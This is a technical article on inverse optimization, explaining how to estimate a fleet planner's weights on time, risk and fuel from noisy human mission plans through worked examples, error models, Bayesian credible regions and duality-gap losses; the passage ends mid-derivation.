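# Fitting utility weights to noisy and inconsistent human plans

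## Inferring a planner's priorities from past plans

Inverse optimization is a family of methods for estimating a decision-maker's objectives from their past decisions. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and constraints and produces a decision. *Inverse Optimization*, a review of the field by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2025), describes the reverse process, which starts with decisions and finds an objective, or a set of constraints, that makes them exactly or approximately optimal. Researchers have applied it to drivers' route choices, electricity consumption and medical treatment plans. Here, the decisions are mission plans for several vehicles, and the unknown is how heavily the planners weighed time against risk, fuel and other criteria.

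The need arises when one person directs many machines. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a current case, the US Department of War's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The operator can hardly plot every route by hand, so an automated planner proposes which vehicle does what and in which order. To rank its proposals, the planner needs weights that set how time, danger and fuel trade off against each other.

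Designers usually fix that rate in advance. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, warn that fixed weights can make a planner opaque to its operator and brittle when mission priorities change. There can also be many weights to set. Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response*, model a swarm of rescue drones that trades completion time, energy, delay, victim coverage and other quantities against one another. That trade-off alone requires seven non-negative weights that sum to 1. Including the weights for regional demand, drone capability, travel distance, reallocation and flight paths, someone has to choose at least 25 numbers.

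Asking operators for their utility weights may not work if they don't think about their priorities in numbers. Earlier work that Clare and colleagues review found that operators planning routes for several aircraft thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimization. But the plans these operators produce are evidence about the trade-offs behind them.

### Features, weights and the forward problem

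An instance is one planning problem with its own tasks, vehicles and constraints: Tuesday's survey of a flooded valley with three aircraft, say. A demonstration is a plan that a person made for a known instance and that now serves as data. Each plan has features, which are its measured costs, such as flight time and exposure to risk. The weights are non-negative numbers that set how much each feature counts, and the total cost of a plan is the weighted sum:

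total cost = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The forward problem is to find the best feasible plan for given weights. Inverse optimization is the problem of finding the weights from the instance and the plan.

A weighted sum is a fairly restrictive form. It assumes, for instance, that an extra minute counts as much on a short mission as on a long one, unless a feature captures the difference. The choice of features therefore matters a lot. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) gives two objectives for the same monitoring mission, one that adds up the costs of all the robots and one that uses only the highest cost of any single robot. An operator who cares about when the last vehicle gets home may look erratic under a model whose time feature is the fleet's total time.

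### Five plans and one unknown weight

Suppose an instance has five feasible plans and two features, time and risk, in arbitrary units. If the two weights sum to 1, a single number w describes them, with w the weight on time and 1 − w the weight on risk.

| Plan | Time | Risk | Total cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w | w ≥ 2/3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 2/3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | w ≤ 1/3 |
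| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | never |
| E | 9 | 9 | 9 | never |

Plan A is fast but dangerous, C is slow but safe, and B is in between. The ranges in the last column come from comparing costs in pairs. A's cost is no higher than B's when 8 − 6w ≤ 4, which means w ≥ 2/3. Going from B to A saves 2 units of time but adds 4 of risk, so A is at least as good as B only for someone who weights a unit of time at least twice as heavily as a unit of risk. By the same reasoning with time and risk swapped, C's cost is no higher than B's when w ≤ 1/3. A and B tie at exactly w = 2/3, and B and C tie at exactly w = 1/3. D and E never have the lowest cost because B takes less time and carries less risk than either.

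A plan can have no w at which its cost is lowest, even when no single other plan is better on both features. Suppose a sixth plan had time 7 and risk 3, making it safer than B and faster than C. Its cost would be 3 + 4w, which is below B's 4 only when w < 1/4 and below C's 2 + 6w only when w > 1/2, so it never has the lowest cost. A person could deliberately choose such a plan, and no weighted sum of time and risk would reproduce the choice.

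### How much one plan reveals

If an operator chooses B without error, w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The choice doesn't narrow w any further, because operators with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 would both choose B.

Further instances narrow the range if they pose different trade-offs. Suppose a second instance offers only two plans, F with time 3 and risk 6, and G with time 5 and risk 4. F is at least as good as G when w ≥ 1/2, so an operator who picked B in the first instance and F in the second has a w between 1/2 and 2/3. Repeating the first instance a hundred times without error would not have narrowed the range, unless w made two plans tie exactly. Similarly, if all the feasible plans in every instance burn the same amount of fuel, the demonstrations reveal nothing about the weight on fuel.

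Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change the ranking of plans. With weights of 3 on time and 1 on risk, A costs 14, B costs 16 and C costs 26. With weights of 30 and 10, every cost is ten times as large and A still has the lowest cost. We can therefore estimate only the ratio between the weights from optimal plans, however many instances there are.

Scaling both weights to zero causes a worse problem. Every plan's weighted total is then zero, so all five plans, including E, tie for lowest, and any set of demonstrations, however careless, counts as optimal. An algorithm that searches for weights that make the data optimal can return this useless answer unless a rule forbids it, so Chan and colleagues exclude the zero vector from the admissible parameters. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 solves both problems, since it rules out zero and keeps one member of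 each family of proportional weights. Fixing the weight on time at 1 would also work, but it leaves no way to describe a person who gives time no weight.

Normalised weights still depend on the units of the features. Halving the unit of time doubles every time figure and moves the boundary between A and B from w = 2/3 to w = 1/2, although the plans have not changed. Shakeel and colleagues normalise each objective before weighting it. This makes the weights easier to compare, but their meaning then depends on the ranges chosen for the normalisation.

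### Linear and mixed-integer programs

With five plans, it is easy to compare all the costs, but a real fleet has too many feasible plans to list. How hard they are to search depends on the form of the forward problem. In a linear program, the decisions are quantities that may take fractional values, and the cost and constraints are straight-line functions of them. Dividing a stock of fuel among three depots is an example. In a mixed-integer linear program, some quantities must be whole numbers.

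Vehicle assignment usually takes the mixed-integer form, because a vehicle either takes a task or does not. Shakeel and colleagues use one variable for each drone-region pair, equal to 1 if the drone goes there and 0 otherwise. The monitoring model in *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* adds whole-number variables for the order in which each robot visits its sites, along with constraints that start every robot at the depot and give every task to a robot with the right sensor. A review, *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), lists mixed-integer linear programming among the exact methods for such problems. The form is attractive because planners can easily add constraints, according to *Structural Integrality in Task Assignment and Path Finding* (2025). However, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays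 fast on every instance as instances grow.

Linear and mixed-integer programs differ even more in the inverse problem. An optimal solution of a linear program has a certificate, a set of numbers called dual values, one for each constraint, which proves that no better solution exists. A fitting method can write the conditions for this certificate as a modest number of equations and inequalities, then search for the weights and dual values together. Chan and colleagues explain that mixed-integer programs have no certificate that can be conveniently written in a small number of equations. A general substitute replaces the dual values with a function, but it leads to an exponential number of variables and constraints.

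A common alternative is to compare the demonstration with other plans a few at a time. Chan and colleagues describe a cutting-plane method that Wang published in 2009. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and solves the forward problem. If some plan scores better than the demonstration, it adds a requirement that the demonstration score at least as well as that plan, then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy every requirement so far.

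Say the demonstration is B and the first guess is w = 0.9. Solving the forward problem returns A, which has a cost of 2.6, compared with 4 for B. For B to cost no more than A, w must be at most 2/3, so the next guess is 2/3, the closest allowed value to the first. At that weight B ties with A and no plan has a lower cost, so the search stops after solving two forward problems. Each forward problem may be slow to solve for a large fleet, and later researchers sped up the method by generating several rival plans in parallel or by searching for them only near the demonstration.

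### From exact fits to approximate ones

Geophysicists studied inverse problems before optimization researchers did. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) trace optimization researchers' interest to papers that Burton and Toint published in 1992 and 1994 on shortest paths in seismology. The model divides a geological zone into cells and assumes that seismic waves take the quickest route through them. Researchers use the arrival times at observation stations to infer how long a wave takes to cross each cell. The same mathematics applies when the unknowns are a planner's preferences instead of crossing times.

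Ahuja and Orlin gave a unified treatment of the exact version of the problem. They start from a feasible solution and a prior guess at the costs, and look for the smallest change to the costs that makes the solution optimal, measured by either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest one. They proved that if the forward problem is a linear program, the inverse problem is too under either measure, so standard software can solve it. They also considered uses other than estimation. For example, a transport authority could look for the lowest tolls that would lead drivers, choosing their own routes, to produce the traffic flow it wants.

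Their cost vector has a separate entry for every decision variable, which gives far more freedom to fit a given solution than a handful of feature weights does. If each of the five plans had its own cost, one could make D optimal by lowering that cost, but no choice of w makes D optimal.

Much of the later literature no longer requires weights that fit the demonstrations perfectly. Chan and colleagues call this approach data-driven inverse optimization. It assigns each demonstration a loss that grows as the plan falls further short of optimal under the candidate weights, then chooses the weights with the lowest average loss. The methods differ mainly in what the loss measures. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses both exact and approximate fitting in a single application. When one supervisor suggests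 paths for a robot team, the method changes the weights as little as possible so that the team's planning algorithm reproduces the suggestion exactly. When several supervisors make suggestions, each with a confidence score, it looks for weights whose plan comes close to them.

### How fast error-free plans pin down the choice

The exact version is still of theoretical interest because it shows how much a learner can infer from demonstrations under the best conditions. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assume that one true set of weights generated every demonstration, that each instance has a single best plan, and that the instances are independent draws from one distribution. The learner selects weights under which all the demonstrations are optimal. The error is the probability that the planner's choice on a new instance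 is not optimal under the fitted weights.

With d unknown parameters and T demonstrations, this error is at most (2/T) × (d + log(1/β)) with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the demonstrations, provided that T is larger than 2 × (d + log(1/β)). For five parameters and β = 0.1, the bound is about 15% with a hundred demonstrations and about 1.5% with a thousand.

The case of a single unknown w illustrates why the rate is 1/T. An instance with two plans that trade time against risk, like F and G, has one threshold value of w at which the better plan changes. Suppose these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After T demonstrations, the nearest thresholds on either side of the true w are each roughly 1/T away, and the fitted w lies between them. The fitted w gives the wrong answer on a new instance only if the new threshold falls between the fitted w and the true one, and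 the chance of that is at most roughly 1/T.

The bound applies to errors in predicted plans and does not directly limit the distance between fitted and true weights. Two quite different sets of weights can predict equally well if hardly any instance separates them. The fitted weights may also make the planner's choice optimal only as one of many tied plans, a loophole that Fatemi and colleagues illustrate with an example. The value w = 2/3 that the cutting-plane search returned for B is a mild case, since A ties with B there. By choosing weights away from such ties, they extend the guarantee to the stricter requirement that the planner's choice be the only optimal plan. They also prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can improve on d/T by more than a constant factor. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, errors fell at about the predicted rate. They leave noisy demonstrations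 to future work.

### Why real plans rarely fit exactly

Usually, no weights perfectly fit the plans people actually made. Suppose an operator submits A on one day and C on another for the same instance. A requires w ≥ 2/3 and C requires w ≤ 1/3, so no value of w fits both. A single D is also enough to rule out every value of w.

More data makes the problem worse, because under an exact fit each new demonstration can only remove weights from the admissible set. If an operator finds the best plan nine times in ten, and the slips are independent, the chance that 20 plans are all optimal under the operator's true weights is about 12%. For 50 plans it is about 0.5%. A single plan that is not optimal under the true weights excludes them, so any weights that still fit every plan exactly are wrong.

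Besides slips, Chan and colleagues' explanations include noisy measurements and context that the analyst did not observe. An operator may route an aircraft around a valley because of a weather report that is missing from the data set. Shi and colleagues note that supervisors in the field receive outside information and may change their preferences along the way. The model may also lack a feature that the operator cared about. In one experiment that Clare and colleagues describe, participants judged plans by their own tolerance for risk as well as by the target value and mission time that their instructions stressed. Even without slips, plans made this way may not fit any set of weights on value and time alone.

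## The kinds of error a plan can contain

Suppose a planner whose true w is 0.8 submits plan B. At that weight A scores 3.2 and B scores 4, where lower is better, so B looks like a mistake. The planner may have chosen A but entered B by accident, or may have weighed risk more heavily than usual that morning, or standing orders may cap risk at 6, which rules out A. The data set contains the same B in every case, but each explanation implies something different about w. Anyone who fits weights to B has to assume one of these explanations, explicitly or implicitly.

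### Where the error enters

Decision-space error enters after the planner has found the best plan, when something such as a typing slip or a faulty log alters the version that reaches the data set. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, model the observed plan as the optimal plan plus zero-mean noise. This works for quantities such as fuel loads, but less well for task assignments, because adding 0.3 to a yes-or-no variable does not give a plan that anyone could fly. For choices from a list, *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a tremble model, in which a person has a fixed probability of making a mistake and otherwise picks the best option.

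Objective-space error occurs earlier. The planner's weights vary from day to day, and the planner finds the best plan for that day's weights. A planner whose w is 0.8 on average might work with 0.75 on Monday and submit A, then work with 0.62 on Tuesday and submit B. If the daily values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, w falls below 2/3 on about 9% of days, and the planner submits B. On nearly all other days, the planner submits A.

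Both kinds of error are random, but they average out in different spaces. The wobbling weights average 0.8, but the resulting plans have a mean time of about 2.2 and a mean risk of about 7.6, compared with 2 and 8 for A. More data will not remove this difference. A is the fastest plan, so every wobble large enough to change the choice leads to a slower and safer plan.

A planner may also compare costs imprecisely and settle for a plan that is nearly as good as the best. Economists describe this with a Fechner model, in which errors are more likely when the options are close in value. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) contrasts this with the tremble model, in which every choice has the same error rate. At w = 0.8, B costs 0.8 more than A, D 1.8 more, C 3.6 more and E 5.8 more, so under a Fechner model B should be the most common mistake and E the rarest. Boltzmann-rational models,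 in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, are a widely used version of this idea.

Systematic deviation recurs in the same circumstances, and collecting more plans does not shrink it. One cause is a rule that the planner follows and the model lacks. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, simulated a production planner who maximises total return but never makes more than five products at one facility. They first fitted a model without this limit to 500 plans, with weights on total return and two related quantities. All three weights came out at 1.00, although the planner maximised only total return. When they added candidate limits to the model, the weight on total return rose to 48.80 while the other two stayed at 1.00.

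Real planners also have such rules. Holani and colleagues found that Amazon delivery drivers tend to finish one group of zones before starting the next, even when a shorter tour would mix them. Even with 6,112 routes to learn from, a model that used only fitted travel costs between zones crossed from group to group 11% to 18% more often than the drivers did.

Sometimes the planner leaves something out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people who demonstrate tasks to a robot as attending unevenly to the features, with a separate reliability value for each feature. A planner with w = 0.5 who forgets about risk submits A, just like someone who considered risk and gave it little weight. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists other recurring departures, including false beliefs and myopia. A myopic dispatcher might send each vehicle to its nearest open task without checking what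 that leaves for the afternoon.

Planners with different priorities can submit different plans without either making an error. For the same instance, a planner with w = 0.8 correctly submits A, and one with w = 0.2 correctly submits C. If nobody recorded who made each plan, the data look as though one person had changed their mind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, separate these two sources of variation in choices between lotteries. People differ from one another, and the same person may also choose differently when a question is repeated, even after a very short interval.

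### What a single plan can exclude

The choice of B rules out very few explanations. A planner with w = 0.8 could have chosen it through a slip, a wobble, a loose comparison or a hidden rule, and a planner with w = 0.5 would have chosen it without any error.

D is more informative. It is not the lowest-cost plan at any w, so neither variation in w, however large, nor a difference in priorities between time and risk can produce it. The remaining explanations are a slip, a loose comparison of costs, or something missing from the model. For instance, a cap on risk might rule out A while a closed corridor rules out B. A planner with w = 0.8 would then choose D, which costs 5, over C, which costs 6.8. A missing feature could have a similar effect. D costs exactly 1 more than B at every w, so a fuel saving worth more than 1 would put D ahead of B.

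Random variation in w cannot explain the earlier plan with time 7 and risk 3 either. Both plans are ruled out only if the variation affects just the feature weights. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which noise perturbs the cost of every decision variable separately. If the variables are five yes-or-no choices, one for each plan, then each plan gets its own random cost and D can have the lowest cost. Echenique and Tserenjigmid draw the same contrast for lotteries. Random tastes never make anyone pick a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative, but independent noise on the value of each lottery can.

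To go further, an analyst needs plans that the same person made for the same instance on many occasions. The table shows what to expect from a planner with w = 0.8, assuming that the tremble model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other plans.

| Source of deviation | Can it explain D? | Repeated plans from one planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tremble | Yes | Mostly A; B, C, D and E equally often |
| Wobbling weights | No | Mostly A, some B, almost never C, never D or E |
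| Loose comparison of costs | Yes | A most often, then B, D, C and E |
| Cap on risk that the model lacks | Not on its own | Always B |
| Different priorities between people | No | Always A, while colleagues submit other plans |

Repeating the same instance cannot reveal every error. A planner who submits B every time because of a hidden cap looks exactly like an error-free planner with w between 1/3 and 2/3, and only instances with other trade-offs can separate the two. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves a related result for linear programs: with K noisy records of one decision, the expected error in the estimate of that decision is at most 2σ/√K, where σ measures the size of the noise. A hundred records therefore reduce the expected error to at most σ/5, but they don't narrow the range of weights any more than error-free repeats do.

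Wobbling weights are an exception, because the share of Bs depends on how far the average w lies above 2/3. But it also depends on the size of the wobble. An average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives B about 9% of the time, and so does an average of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

### From error processes to credible regions

In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) describe three sources of noise: measurement error in data collection, decision-makers' departures from the optimum (bounded rationality), and differences between the form of the model and the way people actually decide. To recover the true weights, however, they assume a single noise term that is added to the optimal plan, has mean zero and is independent of the instance. Measurement error may well satisfy this assumption, but a planner who avoids A whenever risk exceeds a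 cap violates it, because that deviation depends on the instance and always goes in the same direction. They therefore distinguish recovering the true weights, which an estimator can approach as data grow only if the model is right, from making the best predictions the model allows, which it can approach even with a wrong model.

Most fitting methods return one set of weights and no measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) computes a credible region, which is a region of possible weight values that has a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the true weights given the data. This requires specifying how the errors arise, and the paper develops one version of the method for decision-space error and one for objective-space error.

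Their model is hierarchical, meaning that it generates the data in layers. The first layer is the true weights, which have a prior distribution describing how plausible each set of weights is before any plan is seen. The second layer, which nobody observes, is the optimal plan in the decision-space version and the wobbled weights in the objective-space version. The third layer is the observed plan. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probability of the observed plans under each set of weights to give the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is after the plans are seen.

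Suppose that, in the five-plan example, every w is equally plausible at first, and a planner submits the best plan 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. Observing plan B once raises the probability that w lies between 1/3 and 2/3 from 33% to 89%, and observing it again raises the probability to 99%. The posterior stays flat within that range because every w in it has the same best plan. Observing plan D does not change the posterior, because the planner submits D 5% of the time at every w.

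Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi find the same stepped shape in a linear example with decision-space error. With objective-space error, the posterior is smooth. If a planner's w varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of choosing B is about 90% when the mean is 0.5, 50% when it is 2/3 and 9% when it is 0.8. Observing B therefore makes means near the middle of the range more likely.

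### Sampling the weights

The posterior has no closed form, so the three researchers draw samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. For decision-space error, the algorithm starts with weights drawn from the prior, solves the forward problem for every instance and computes how probable the observed plans are given those solutions. It then proposes slightly different weights and solves all the forward problems again. With a flat prior and symmetric proposals, it always accepts weights that make the observed plans more probable, and it accepts worse ones with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. After thousands of rounds, with the early ones discarded, the visited weights approximate the posterior.

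For objective-space error, the sampling loop doesn't need to solve forward problems. The algorithm first solves one inverse problem for each observed plan to recover the wobbled weights behind it. It then samples central weights around which the recovered ones could plausibly scatter. This is much faster, but a plan such as B fits every w from 1/3 to 2/3, and the algorithm keeps a single value from that range and treats it as observed. The researchers acknowledge that the result therefore only approximates the posterior, and argue that the effect shrinks as varied instances accumulate.

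The tests of both versions used simulated problems with 20 unknown weights, linear objectives, and either linear or quadratic constraints. Each data set had between 50 and 1,000 plans, and each experiment ran 100 times. The 95% credible regions contained the true weights in 93% to 99% of the repetitions. With 100 repetitions, chance alone would move a true rate of 95% by about two percentage points, so these figures are about as good as one could expect.

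The regions differed much more in size. The table gives results for the lower of two noise levels. Spread is the typical angle between sampled weights and their average direction, scaled for the number of dimensions.

| Constraints and error | Spread, 50 plans | Spread, 1,000 plans | Time, 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decision-space | 42.6° | 3.3° | 22.6 hours |
| Linear, objective-space | 40.0° | 7.8° | 11 minutes |
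| Quadratic, decision-space | 11.0° | 3.7° | 6.5 hours |
| Quadratic, objective-space | 21.6° | 5.6° | 6 minutes |

With 50 plans and linear constraints, the regions contain the true weights mainly because they are very wide. Quadratic constraints help because they give the feasible region a curved boundary, where each optimal plan corresponds to one direction of the weights. Vehicle assignment looks more like the linear case, since many different weights can produce the same plan. The current method also doesn't apply to vehicle assignment, because it requires a convex forward problem, which excludes whole-number decisions.

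### When the assumed process is wrong

The three researchers tested each algorithm only on data from the error process it was designed for. Their coverage figures apply when the analyst has chosen the right process, and the credible region leaves out uncertainty about that choice.

The planner with w = 0.8 and a hidden cap on risk submits B all ten times. Under the tremble model above, the posterior probability that w exceeds 2/3 is then about one in a trillion. The inferred range of w is narrower than the original but excludes the true value, and every further B makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in learning reward functions, no number of demonstrations removes the bias that arises when the expert's behaviour departs from the assumed model.

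In general, a posterior from a wrong model settles on the parameters whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one. Even if those are the true parameters, the credible region around them can be the wrong size. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) shows that credible regions can be too narrow or too wide in a class of models where the centre is right in the long run. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

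Switching to the objective-space algorithm would not correct for the planner's hidden cap. It would recover ten values of w between 1/3 and 2/3, one for each B, and centre its region among them.

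## Measuring how far each plan falls short: suboptimality and duality gap

A credible region requires an explicit model of how errors arise. A simpler approach measures how much worse each demonstration is than the best feasible plan, without modelling the errors. Under a candidate set of weights, the suboptimality gap of a demonstration is its cost minus the cost of the best feasible plan. The gap is zero if the demonstration is optimal and positive if it is feasible but not optimal. The suboptimality loss is the average gap over all demonstrations.

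### Nine As and one D

Suppose a planner with a true w of 0.8 handles the five-plan instance ten times, submitting A nine times and D once by mistake. For any w of at least 2/3, A is the best plan, so the nine A submissions have no gap. D has a gap of 5 − (8 − 6w) = 6w − 3, so the average loss over the ten demonstrations is 0.6w − 0.3. This loss grows with w, so its lowest value in this range is 0.1, at w = 2/3.

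For w between 1/3 and 2/3, B is the best plan. Each A then has a gap of 4 − 6w and D has a gap of 1, so the average loss is 3.7 − 5.4w. The loss falls as w rises and also reaches 0.1 at w = 2/3. Below 1/3 it is higher still, so the fitted value is exactly w = 2/3. The true value, 0.8, has a loss of 0.18.

Without the slip, D, every w from 2/3 to 1 would have fitted perfectly. That one D moves the estimate to 2/3, where A and B tie, so an automated planner using the fitted weight might propose B to someone who chose A nine times out of ten. Collecting more As does not help, because even with one D among a thousand plans, the loss above 2/3 is 0.006w − 0.003, which still rises with w and keeps the fit at 2/3.

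Replacing the D with B, C or E gives the same estimate. Of the five plans, A has the least time relative to its risk, so mistakenly choosing any other plan makes the planner look more careful about risk and lowers the estimate of w.

### Replacing the best cost with a bound

The loss contains the cost of the best plan, which changes with the weights. In a linear program, duality removes the need to search for that plan separately for each candidate set of weights.

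Write the forward problem as minimising c·x subject to Mx ≥ b. Here x is the list of decisions, c holds their costs under the candidate weights, and M and b describe the constraints. The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose non-negative dual values λ, one for each constraint, such that Mᵀλ = c. In other words, adding up the constraints in the proportions λ reproduces the cost function.
2. Every feasible plan then satisfies c·x = λ·Mx ≥ λ·b, so λ·b is a lower bound on the cost of every feasible plan, including the best one.
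3. By strong duality, the highest bound of this kind equals the best cost. The suboptimality gap of an observed plan y is therefore the smallest value of c·y − λ·b over all permitted λ. This difference is the duality gap.
4. Since the fit minimises the gap over the weights as well, it can choose the weights and λ together.

In the dual form, the weights and λ are only added or multiplied by known numbers. Using the unknown best plan directly would have multiplied unknown weights by unknown decisions. When costs are linear in the weights, the fit is a linear program, which is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

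The five-plan example becomes a linear program if the decisions are the shares of each plan in a mixture. The dual values then reduce to a single number μ, which may not exceed the cost of any plan. The average cost of nine As and one D is 0.9 × (8 − 6w) + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 − 5.4w, so the fit is:

minimise 7.7 − 5.4w − μ

subject to μ ≤ 8 − 6w, μ ≤ 4, μ ≤ 2 + 6w and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

The limits from D and E are 5 and 9, which have no effect because μ is already at most 4. The solution is w = 2/3 and μ = 4, with a loss of 0.1, as before.

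This program depends on the demonstrations only through their average cost. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a general version of this result from Babier and colleagues, who showed that fitting the duality gap to many plans is equivalent to fitting it to their average when all the plans are feasible and belong to the same instance. Here the average plan has time 2.3 and risk 7.7. Eighteen As and two Ds have that average, and so do nineteen As and one C. The loss is therefore the same for a planner who twice submitted a plan worse than B on both features as for one who once chose the opposite extreme.

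Each new instance needs its own λ, so the program grows with the number of instances. Chan and colleagues explain that repeated plans for one instance can share a single λ.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap, used so far, is the observed cost minus the best cost. The relative gap is that difference divided by the best cost. At w = 0.8, D has an absolute gap of 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 and a relative gap of 1.8/3.2, or about 56%.

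The choice between absolute and relative gaps matters when missions differ in size. Suppose a planner submits A in the five-plan instance, which is optimal only if w ≥ 2/3. In a second, larger instance, the planner submits a safe plan with time 50 and risk 40 instead of a fast plan with time 30 and risk 60. The safe plan is optimal only if w ≤ 1/2. Minimising the sum of the absolute gaps gives w = 1/2, because a small percentage error on the larger mission adds more to the sum than a big one on the smaller mission. Minimising the sum of the relative gaps gives w = 2/3.

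Absolute gaps make sense if the analyst believes planners tolerate a fixed number of wasted minutes, and relative gaps if they tolerate a fixed percentage. Relative gaps can become very large when the best cost is close to zero, because they divide by it. They also don't protect the fit from slips, since fitting nine As and one D with relative gaps again gives w = 2/3.

Minimising a ratio is generally harder than minimising a difference, but one can avoid the ratio when the repeated plans all come from one instance. The overall scale of the weights is arbitrary, so one can fix it by setting the best cost to 1 instead of making the weights sum to 1. The relative gap is then the observed cost minus 1.

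### Fitting with only a solver

The dual derivation fails for mixed-integer problems because they have no compact dual. But the loss is still well defined, and a solver for the forward problem is enough to minimise it.

The solver finds the best plan for the current weights. The observed plan's features minus this plan's features give a subgradient of the gap, which is a generalized slope for functions with kinks. The solver's plan is still feasible under any other weights, so the best cost there is no higher than that plan's cost, and the gap is at least the new weights times the same feature difference. The difference therefore defines a linear function of the weights that equals the gap at the current weights and never exceeds it elsewhere. Because such a function exists for every set of weights, the loss is convex even though the set of plans is not.

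The algorithm averages the differences over all demonstrations, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and replaces them with the nearest non-negative weights that sum to 1. If people's plans take more time than the solver's, the weight on time goes down.

In the nine-A-one-D example, the search starts at w = 0.9. The solver returns A, so the As contribute nothing and D contributes +3 for time and −3 for risk, which makes the average differences +0.3 and −0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.87 and 0.13. After eight such steps w is 0.66, just below 2/3, and the solver returns B. The As now account for most of the average difference, which is −1.7 for time and +3.7 for risk, and the next step raises w to 0.93. The steps have to shrink over time for the search to settle at 2/3.

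Each step requires solving the forward problem once per instance, which may be slow for a large fleet. Li and colleagues use a similar gradient for a smoothed version of the loss and reduce the work by computing it on a random batch of demonstrations at each step. If the solver stops early with a good but suboptimal plan, the computed gap is smaller than the real one.

### When random errors cancel

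The true weights still minimise the expected loss when the data set records the features of the truly best plan plus noise, provided the noise has mean zero in every instance. Because the cost is linear in the features, the recorded cost under any candidate weights is that plan's cost plus the weighted noise, which also averages zero. The expected gap therefore equals the gap for the noise-free plan, which is never negative and is zero at the true weights.

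The errors cancel only if the loss keeps the sign of each gap. Suppose the planner always submits A, but a faulty log records its risk as 7 or 9 equally often. At w = 0.8, the recorded costs are 3.0 and 3.4, and the true best cost is 3.2. The gaps of −0.2 and +0.2 cancel, and the signed loss is zero for every w from 2/3 to 1, just as it would be without noise. With absolute values, the average loss over the same range is 1 − w. The fit then moves to w = 1, where risk has no weight and its noise no longer affects the loss. Chan and colleagues define the loss with absolute values, while Li and colleagues keep the sign. The two definitions agree when every recorded plan is feasible.

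Even when the argument applies, the true weights may not be the only minimisers. Li and colleagues simulated noisy data by adding normally distributed noise to optimal decisions. The methods they tested included the variational-inequality loss, which is identical to the suboptimality loss when costs are linear. In one example, increasing the data from 50 to 1,000 observations reduced the average squared distance between the fitted and true decisions from 3.90 to 1.60, but the error in the weights rose from 3.81 to 4.56. In another, the fitted weights shrank towards zero while keeping the right signs, so the predicted decisions were perfect but the weights were useless. Rules such as fixing the sum of the weights did not help much. Li and colleagues' own method adds a small quadratic term to the forward problem, and in the first example its weight error fell from 1.30 to 0.38.

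The available guarantees also concern the loss instead of the weights, so a fit can meet them and still have the wrong weights. Chan and colleagues review one such bound for linear forward problems. With high probability, the expected gap on a new instance exceeds the average gap in the data by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

### Why human errors point inward

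A faulty log can record an infeasible plan, but the plans people submit usually have to be feasible. If the best plan is unique, the noise in feasible plans can't have mean zero unless the planner never errs. Every other feasible plan scores worse than the best one under the true weights, so any error worsens the average score, whereas zero-mean noise would leave it unchanged.

Usually only one plan is best. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if a linear program has a bounded feasible set and its costs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one it has a single best solution, which lies at a corner. Feasible errors can only move the plan inward from that corner. In the ten demonstrations, the average plan had a time of 2.3 and a risk of 7.7, compared with 2 and 8 for A, and no feasible error could have moved it the opposite way.

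Having many different instances does not remove the bias. Take two-plan instances with thresholds t spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier error-free example. The faster plan saves 1 − t units of time but adds t units of risk, and the planner picks the worse plan with probability p regardless of how much worse it is. If v is the true weight on time, the expected loss at w is

(1 − 2p)(w − v)²/2 + p(w² + (1 − w)²)/2.

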